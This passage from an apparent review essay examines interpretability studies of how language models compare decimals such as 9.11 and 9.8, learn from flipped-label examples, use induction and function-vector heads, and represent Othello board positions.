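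Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. In the other tests, too, reasoning removed most errors where a model could write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, as with second-letter acronyms. It left many errors in reading a picture or keeping track of identical items, where the information may be wrong or lost before the model writes anything. With unlikely cipher messages, reasoning removed only some of the errors. o1 decoded far more of these messages than GPT-4 but still did much better on likely ones. Errors in comparing decimals, such as 9.11 and 9.8, are a separate problem and may depend more on a number's familiar uses than on its rarity.

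For exact tasks, the data claim held up well. Older models did better when the answer was likely or the task was common, and o1 still showed both effects, though the gap Razeghi and colleagues found between frequent and rare numbers may arise partly because the frequent numbers are easier. The mechanism claim fails for arithmetic in GPT-J and the other models that researchers examined internally, because these models use rules that apply to whole groups of sums. Marcus's remark that models learn addition piecemeal still fairly describes a bag of heuristics, but he went too far in treating this as a failure to generalise, since a few hundred small rules can together solve sums that no one has written down. The limit claim is weakest for the rare task versions that GPT-4 could hardly do, because o1 did most of them about as well as the common versions.

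## The claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In July 2024, Sun Nan received 13.8% of the online vote on the Chinese singing contest *Singer 2024*, placing him ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore, who received 13.11%. Some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number. People who asked chatbots got mixed answers, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). A simpler version of the question, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, soon spread online. Zhang (2024) reported in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* that eight of 12 popular models got it wrong, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers later often used 9.11 and 9.8, which produce the same mistake.

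The popular explanation is that models have read too much about software, where version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. Zhu (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, concludes that the right answer depends on context. If models misread a question about numbers as one about versions, a clearer question should help. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value" in a follow-up message, according to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). But a follow-up is also a sign that the first answer was wrong, and with only two options, a model that changes its wrong answer will be right.

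### Neurons for Bible verses

In October 2024, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested the explanation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta (*Monitor*, 2024). Transluce already had short descriptions, written by a language model, of what each neuron in Llama responds to. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. When Llama called 9.11 larger, the active neurons included some whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. Bible verses are ordered like software versions, so Genesis 9:11 comes after Genesis 9:8.

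Transluce gave the model 1,280 comparisons, and it got 55% right, which is little better than guessing. When the researchers silenced 500 neurons described as Bible-related, accuracy rose to 76%. Silencing neurons described as relating to version numbers had a smaller effect. Silencing groups of neurons in combination gave only slightly higher accuracy than silencing the Bible neurons alone, though Transluce reports the figure as 77% in one place and 79% in another. Silencing randomly chosen neurons brought no comparable gain.

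Chance can't explain an improvement of 21 points. With 1,280 comparisons, the standard error of a score near 55% is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1280) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

Transluce gave three reasons why the cause is less certain. The silenced neurons may have interfered with the comparison without representing 9.11 as coming after 9.8. Many neurons have several roles, so silencing them may have changed something that their descriptions don't mention. The choice of neurons may also be overfitted to these comparisons and not work on others.

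The possibility of distraction is a serious problem for the folk explanation. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce a letter from the founders* used the same tool on another error, Llama's answer that "berry" contains no letter r. Neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed them, Llama gave the correct count of two. Nothing about rupees implies that "berry" has no r, so suppressing irrelevant neurons can apparently correct an answer even when their associations don't supply the wrong one. This is only one example, but the Bible neurons could have interfered in the same way.

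The random-neuron control doesn't rule this out. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that this model's scores on four standard tests fell to zero only after nearly 10% of its neurons were removed at random. Transluce silenced about 0.1%, and silencing that many at random would probably have little effect on any task. A better control would be 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have descriptions unrelated to verses, versions or dates.

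Researchers can also choose neurons by what they do instead of by their descriptions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) measured how much of each neuron's output went into the part of the activations that carried the answer to an addition problem, and identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers switched off these neurons to test whether they were necessary, and separately switched off all the others in the layer to test how much the 28 could do alone. They also checked the effect on new wordings of the task, which is a partial safeguard against overfitting.

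### Lining up the digits

The error may instead come from how models represent numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the kinds of mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. The answer 633 has only one wrong digit, even though it is off by 200.

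Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern when it compared whole numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model relied on a single approximate measure of size, it should have made many more errors comparing 500 with 501 than comparing 500 with 600.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit from the activations as a position on a circle:

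digit d → (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

This resembles the ten-position dial in the research on addition, but each digit has its own dial. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions were right less than 1% of the time.

To check whether the model uses these digits, the researchers moved one of them halfway round its circle, which adds 5 and drops any carry. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model complete "375 + 0 =" with 325. The model gave the exact intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close. An earlier method, which edits the number's size directly, succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore affect the output, but the model probably also holds the number in another form.

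Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so applying their account to 9.11 is an extrapolation. Digits alone don't produce the error either, because comparing 9.11 and 9.8 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer. The model must also line the digits up wrongly. Llama reads the part after the decimal point as one token, "11" or "8", and could compare these tokens in two ways:

| How the model treats the part after the point | First digits it compares | Number it calls larger |
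|---|---|---|
| As a whole number | 1 ten in "11", 0 tens in "8" | 9.11 |
| As a decimal | 1 tenth in "11", 8 tenths in "8" | 9.8 |

Ni also attributes the error to comparing the last tokens, but argues for this rather than showing it by experiment. Models sometimes make this mistake in their written working. In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a much smaller model trained on a reasoning model's output rewrote 8.9 as 8.90 before comparing it with 8.11 and got the right answer. The extra zero lines up the digits. Written working may not match what happens inside the network, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition showed, but here the written step would be enough to cause or prevent the error.

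Models take similar shortcuts with units of measurement. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m. The models' choices depended on the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and changing the activations for these cues could shift the answers. This fits rough rules better than an exact conversion to one unit. Comparing the 11 in 9.11 with the 8 in 9.8, without first converting both to hundredths, would be the same kind of shortcut.

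But models also represent the overall size of a number. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose correctly only 55% of the time, although a probe could read the right choice from its activations 95% of the time. So the model may encode the correct comparison and still give the wrong answer. The team didn't change those activations to test whether the model uses this information when it answers.

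The explanation based on digits is compatible with the one based on versions and verses. Versions and verses are correctly ordered by treating the part after the point as a whole number, so a model could have learned the habit from them. It could also have learned it from ordinary whole numbers, which are far more common. Children new to decimals often make the same mistake without knowing anything about software versions.

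### One question in different formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the error depends on the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 9.11 as the larger number in its usual chat format and when "Q:" and "A:" marked the question and answer, but gave 9.8 when the same question was followed by "Answer:". The numbers and the model's training were the same throughout, so neither the way the model splits 9.11 into tokens nor its familiarity with verse or version numbers can be enough to cause the error.

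Sandoval traced this influence to layer 10. Copying the output of that layer's attention heads from a successful run into a failing one corrected the answer, and copying it the other way caused the error. Doing the same in layer 9 or 11 didn't correct the answer.

This would be strong evidence if it held for many pairs of numbers, but Sandoval's own table covers only five:

| Pair | Error with "Q:" and "A:" | Repair at layer 10 |
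|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | No | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | No | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | No | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Yes | Failed |

The error occurred in two pairs, and the repair worked for one, but Sandoval writes that it succeeded for 80% of the pairs. The reported 1,000 successful trials add little evidence, because the model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. An appendix lists the prompt with "Q:" and "A:" as the working one, which contradicts the main text.

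Sandoval's most surprising claim is that the even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 compare numbers and that any eight of them are enough for the repair. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for odd and even heads to differ. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times, as Sandoval describes, would take more than 6.5 million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the reported four to five hours of computing. The claims about individual heads need replication, but the basic finding about format is more credible, since Haiku's response to the name Michael Batkin also changed with the format.

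The pairs that Llama got right are a problem for the simplest explanations. Version 8.12 comes after version 8.7, and 12 is larger than 7, so a rule learned from versions and a whole-number comparison both predict an error on this pair, but Llama got it right. Both of its errors involved a number ending in .11, so dates such as September 11 could have influenced them, but five pairs are far too few to tell.

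### Newer models

Evidence on current models is mostly indirect. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on decimals of increasing length. All three were released before the strongest models of late 2026. Claude stayed accurate on much longer decimals than the other two. Ni attributes this to differences in how the models split numbers into tokens, but the models also differ in many other ways.

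Kelly and colleagues started their exam from elementary errors that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Only 12 of the 544 questions test basic arithmetic, perhaps because the models used to select questions made few arithmetic mistakes. Leading models now probably compare 9.11 and 9.8 correctly almost every time, although these results don't rule out occasional failures or errors with longer decimals.

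### From silenced neurons to training text

Silencing neurons can show that an answer depends on them, but not which texts taught the model to respond that way. A neuron whose description mentions the Bible may respond to many kinds of numbered text, including software manuals, so the larger effect of the Bible neurons doesn't establish that Bible verses rather than software versions caused the error. Meta hasn't published Llama's training text, so outside researchers can't count how often 9.11 follows 9.8 there as a verse, version or date. A direct test would train small models on texts that differ only in whether they contain such numbering and compare the models' mistakes. Until someone does this, the claim that such numbering in the training text caused this error remains plausible but untested.

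Later research supports the claim about mechanism less well. Silencing neurons gives a network no new knowledge, so if Llama got 270 more answers right by comparing decimals, it already had some way to compare them. But the intervention may only have made the model prefer numbers with fewer decimal places, which would help with 9.11 and 9.8 but cause errors on pairs such as 9.81 and 9.2. Whichever explanation is right, the digit experiments show that a closely related Llama model represents the parts of a number and uses them in its output, which is more than an association between "9.11" and the words around it.

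The limit claim fails even for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered correctly when the prompt was formatted differently. Further training also raised the model's score on Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons between notations from 55% to 96%.

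## Flipped labels in the examples given to a model

Changing the prompt's format was enough to make Llama compare 9.11 and 9.8 correctly. A prompt can also include solved examples of a task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and models often do the task better with them. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Examples with flipped labels can show whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt. For instance, a prompt might label every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive". Praise goes with the word "positive" in ordinary text, so a model that only matches familiar patterns should disregard the flipped labels and call the next good review "positive", while a model that learns from the examples should call it "negative".

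### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried a milder change, giving the examples random labels. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

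Other changes to the examples often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Prompts that listed only texts or only labels worked about as well as prompts with no examples, or worse. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out an answer.

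Min and colleagues wrote that if learning means picking up the link between texts and labels, their findings suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt. On this view, a model has already connected praise with "positive" in training, and the examples only indicate which task to do. They added that in-context learning may not work for a task if the model hasn't already learned the link between its texts and labels, which is a cautious form of the limit claim. But the labels mattered in some cases. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial texts, and nearly 10 points on classification in general when every label was wrong.

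### Labels that are all wrong

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels, up to all of them, but scored answers against the true labels. A model that followed the flipped examples would therefore fall below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its usual answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the examples most of the time. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

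In a second test, the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no link to the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. The largest models could even classify inputs by which side of a linear boundary they fell on, using only the examples to locate the boundary.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because random labels cancel out. Suppose a model has to label a good review, and its preference for "negative" over "positive" is

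preference = −h + w · (flipped examples − correct examples)

Here h is the strength of the habit from training, and w is how much each example counts. A preference above zero produces the answer "negative". With invented values of h = 2 and 16 examples, two models would have these preferences:

| Weight of each example | All labels correct | Half correct, half flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
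| w = 0.05 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| w = 0.2 | −5.2 | −2.0 | **+1.2** |

Both models look the same with random labels, although one gives each example four times as much weight. Random labels would mislead the second model only if at least 14 of the 16 were flipped, which happens by chance in about one in 480 prompts. Good performance with random labels therefore doesn't show that a model ignores them. The choice of models also matters. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues group with the small models because of how it behaved.

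Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. He tested eight open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, gave them up to eight examples, and found a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But he defines this rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. For a good review, the true label is "positive" and the flipped one is "negative". No answer can be both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

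His accuracy figures give a different picture. These are for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.7% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 91.9% | 37.4% |

With eight flipped examples, this fairly small model followed them in 62.6% of its answers. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples for each label, so Krishna Kumar may have used too few to see how far accuracy would fall. Size isn't the only influence. The chat version of the same Llama model had an accuracy of 47.4%, and Google's Gemma 3 4B still had 81.6%. Wei and colleagues also found that PaLM models trained to follow instructions were worse at following flipped labels, although they were better at learning "foo" and "bar".

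### Copying from earlier in the prompt

A defender of the mechanism claim can accept that large models follow flipped labels, because a model might only be repeating words that appear together in the prompt. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, do something very close to this.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, use the bird name "waxwing" as an example, which a model may read as the three tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the name appears once in a prompt, and much later the token "w" appears again:

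1. **Each position records the previous token.** A head in an earlier layer copies information one place forward. The activations for "ax" now also show that "w" came before it, and those for "wing" show that "ax" did.
2. **The second "w" finds a match.** The induction head compares the current token with these records, and most of its attention goes to "ax".
3. **The head copies what it found.** It raises the score of "ax" as the next token. Once the model has written "ax", the same steps lead to "wing".

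This amounts to counting n-grams with the prompt as the corpus. The only earlier "w" was followed by "ax", so the estimate of P(ax | w) is 1.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that the resemblance can go further. An exact match is often missing, so older n-gram models blended counts for long contexts with counts for shorter ones. A two-layer transformer can do the same by giving each earlier position a weight of

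e^(β · number of matching tokens)

The probability of a word is then its share of the total weight. For example, a prompt might contain "old cat sleeps", "new cat runs" and "new dog barks", and end with "old cat". "Sleeps" has two matching words before it, "runs" has one and "barks" has none, so if e^β is 3, their weights are 9, 3 and 1. If we ignore positions that straddle two phrases, the model would give "sleeps" a probability of 69%, "runs" 23% and "barks" 8%.

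D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences of five symbols, in which each symbol depended on the two before it, and found the attention patterns their formula predicts. A co-occurrence explanation describes the mechanism in these networks almost completely. But the networks had only two layers, and the result doesn't establish that induction heads in large language models use the same weighting.

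If induction heads count co-occurrences, they count them in the prompt and not in the training text, so they can continue even a sequence of random tokens.

Simple copying also has trouble with flipped labels. The prompt ends with "Label:", and "positive" and "negative" follow that word about equally often earlier in the prompt, so matching the last token doesn't favor either. The model has to consider both whether the new review is good or bad and how the examples label such reviews.

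### Heads that represent the task

Some attention heads produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task in the examples, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers find these heads by intervention. They first average a head's output over many prompts of the kind "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task, and insert the average:

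score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt with the average inserted) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "dirty" after "clean" rises from 5% to 20%, the head's score is 0.15. The average comes from prompts with many different answers, so it can't simply be carrying the word "dirty".

Induction heads and function-vector heads had both been candidates for the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the output of selected heads with its average across tasks and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. At first, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But the two kinds are related. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both, yet function-vector heads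 typically scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads.

The researchers therefore repeated the test, keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

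Earlier researchers had often instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads did influence this measure in all but the smallest models, presumably because long texts repeat names and phrases. Yin and Steinhardt argue that the field had confused the ability to predict repeated text with the ability to do a task from examples.

Induction heads may still help a model develop function-vector heads. In the models tracked during training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Several heads changed from induction heads into function-vector heads, and none changed in the other direction.

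Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether more induction would improve in-context learning. They trained models with up to a billion weights and mixed short snippets into the ordinary training text, each a string of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. This made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve in-context learning. On simple tasks such as picking an item from a list, the largest model did best when it was trained on ordinary text alone.

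However, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed these models more than removing random heads did. This qualifies Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion for small models but may not contradict it, since they saw the same effect before they accounted for heads that score highly on both measures.

### Copying a meaning instead of a word

Feucht and colleagues found that models copy in two ways. Token heads copy the next token, while concept heads attend to the end of a whole word and copy its meaning. For example, when the next token to write in "waxwing" is "ax", a concept head still attends to "wing".

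Removing the top 32 token heads made Llama 2 7B paraphrase a sentence it would normally have copied exactly, and made Llama 3 8B rewrite a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression. Removing concept heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. The separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

The team also transplanted the output of concept heads between translation prompts. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Transplanting function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning. So the model, unlike a table of which words follow which, represents an answer's meaning and its language partly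 in separate components, and can combine them in a way that neither prompt asked for.

### Rules about arbitrary words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B on sequences of randomly chosen words, so that familiar associations couldn't help. Each sequence followed either the ABA rule, which repeats the first word ("pen sky pen"), or the ABB rule, which repeats the second ("pen sky sky"). After two examples of a rule, the model was given the start of a third sequence with new words, such as "cup moon", and completed it correctly 95% of the time. Plain induction can't help here, because neither word has occurred before.

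Marcus and colleagues had used this kind of task in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, as evidence that people represent abstract rules.

The researchers propose three steps. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and mark their roles, such as "same as the first". Heads in the middle layers predict the next role. Later heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example and output it.

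To check whether the early and middle heads carry roles or words, they paired prompts with the same correct answer:

| Prompt | Rule | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First word returns | cup moon | cup |
| Source of the transplant | Second word returns | moon cup | cup |

If a head carried the word "cup", moving its output from the second prompt to the first would change nothing. If it carried the role "second word", the first prompt should now lead to "moon", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. Moving the output of a small number of heads shifted the scores towards "moon". Removing these heads quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, while removing control heads had a similar effect only when almost all of them were gone.

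This is stronger evidence against the mechanism claim than the flipped labels, because a link to a particular word can't produce the shift. But it comes from one model and a very simple task, and the transplants used only 20 prompts. The heads that predict the role were largely the same as those that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores, compared with 0.13 for ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues also found that the roles were not perfectly abstract, because the activations kept some information about the actual words.

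### Task representations that depend on format

That impurity is larger in some tasks. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same task from open questions and from multiple-choice questions. The vectors from the two formats were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common, whereas vectors that represented only the task should have been similar.

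The difference affected the output. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty" after a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. A function vector for opposites taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words, apparently "sucré" and "doux", both meaning "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points.

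A different set of heads represented the task more consistently across formats. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but their effects were generally weaker than those of function vectors from a matching format. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model's most abstract representations are not the ones that mainly drive its answers. The mechanism that does drive them mixes the task with surface details, as critics of language models would expect. But the French vector still pushed the model towards an opposite, so it encoded more than the format.

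### A false statement about a capital

Flipped labels conflict with a habit from training. A prompt can also conflict with a stored fact by stating something false. Models recall such facts through the route described for Harry Shearer's nationality. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others.

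Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a correlation of 0.48 between size and the share of such answers. Larger models also follow flipped labels more readily, which seems to conflict with this result, but 32 consistent examples are good evidence that the prompt uses labels in an unusual way, while one false sentence about Poland is more likely to be a mistake. Larger models have also memorized more facts that can override the prompt.

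The co-occurrence explanation predicts that models will answer from memory more often for countries that training texts mention more. This was true of 17 of the 31 models, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals so well that frequency no longer matters. They acknowledge that they used general word frequencies, which may differ from those in the training text.

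Wording had a larger effect than frequency. Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Adding about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that repeated the false capital from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same text often had the opposite effect. Text about plant cells is not evidence that London is the capital of Poland, so these models don't resolve the conflict based on which source is more reliable. The sensitivity to wording fits surface matching better, though the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

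For learning from examples, the data claim is partly right. Patterns learned in training determine the answer when the examples cancel out or carry little weight. In about half of the models tested, how often a country appears in the training data helps predict when the model will give the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt. The mechanism claim describes induction heads well if it also covers associations within the prompt. It fails for Llama 3 70B, where moving a role from one prompt to another made the model favour a word that was correct in neither. The suggestion that in-context learning may work only for links a model already has was reasonable for the models of 2022, but larger models soon learned from a prompt to label good reviews "negative" or "foo".

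## A board position inside a model trained on Othello moves

Tracking a chess game is much harder than tracking which word came first, because every move changes what the players may do next. Marcus points out that language models can't reliably follow the rules of chess, even though their training text contains those rules and millions of games. He concludes that the models extract statistical tendencies without fully deriving the right abstractions, and he denies that they have a world model.

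Illegal moves alone don't show that a model has no record of the board. A model will also make them if it has a few pieces in the wrong place, or if it tracks every piece but sometimes misapplies a rule. Legal moves are also weaker evidence of a board record than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

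### Twenty million lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a model instead. They chose Othello, where two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares where players placed their discs, so finding the position requires working out every capture.

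The team trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. The lists contained no rules or colours, and no sign that the squares form a grid. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four opening moves, and trained the model again. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

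The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. On the untrained copy, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 25% of the time, so they couldn't compute the board from just any record of the moves. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a nonlinear probe might still have done some of the computing itself.

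### Changing one disc in the activations

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's activations until the probe reported that a disc had changed colour, let the model finish its computation, and checked which moves it now predicted. Changing a disc's colour can make a legal move illegal. Suppose an opponent's disc lies directly between one of the current player's discs and an empty square. The player can move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If the middle disc changes colour, the move becomes illegal unless it traps discs along another line.

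They did this for 1,000 positions, changing one square in each. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the model's top ten predictions and counted the moves that were wrongly included or missing. The model's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

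This is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because the edit would have had no effect if the model didn't use the board to predict moves. Random damage could also have changed the predictions, but it would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves for the altered position. The unreachable boards also make memorisation an unlikely explanation, because no training game could have included them.

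### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues thought the model represented the board nonlinearly because linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for this distinction were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for absolute colours.

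A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, here a·m + b·t + c, where m marks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and t marks whose turn it is. To read colours correctly, the probe would need a to be positive on Black's turns and negative on White's, but its weights are fixed. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when the activations contain everything needed to work out the colours. The model doesn't need absolute colours, because both players follow the same rules.

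This also made editing simple. To turn a disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to the activations in each layer:

x′ = x + α·d

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction for "mine" on that square, and α sets the strength of the edit. The average number of errors was 0.10, about the same as with the earlier method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These probes are weighted sums, which are too simple to replay a game, so they were probably not computing the board themselves.

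Some of the board is easy to guess without working out any captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline board on which discs never change colour. The probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

In the same test, 0.06% of the model's top predictions were illegal overall, but 1.33% were illegal after a player had no legal move and had to pass. The lists of moves don't mark passes, so the model may be predicting a move for the wrong player. This model makes some illegal moves even though it tracks the board.

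### Many rules for small parts of the board

A person could follow the list of moves by updating a board after each one. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers for updates. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues found that many neurons follow local rules instead. One neuron's rule was roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". This is only a good guess, because the move to A4 may have captured discs along a different line. In that case, B4 and C4 kept their colours, and other rules have to correct the error.

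Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting each neuron with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the answers explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The researchers then chose a line of discs that makes a particular move legal and switched off the neurons that respond to that line. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the model must also have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

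Nanda and colleagues found signs that the model also uses shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, it often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board became fully correct. Empty squares are more likely to be legal late in the game, so simpler cues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the model uses the shortcuts alongside the board representation.

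Critics can fairly say that a person understands Othello differently. A person applies one rule about trapping discs to every square and could do the same on a larger board. The network has separate rules for separate squares, so it would have none for the new ones. But a collection of local rules can still compute a world model, just as the rules for arithmetic can compute a sum. The network's rules concern which discs lie on which squares, which the training text never states.

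### Two routes to the same corner

The world model a transformer learns can also be partly wrong, as the impossible taxi routes in Manhattan showed. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and probes could recover the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

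To test whether the models had a coherent map, the researchers used the fact that the available routes depend on where a driver is, not on how the driver got there. If two journeys have reached the same corner and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations for both. If two journeys are in different positions, it should recognise continuations that are possible for one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to Othello-GPT and to a version trained on championship games. They also replaced some of the models' choices with random legal ones, as if a driver had met a detour:

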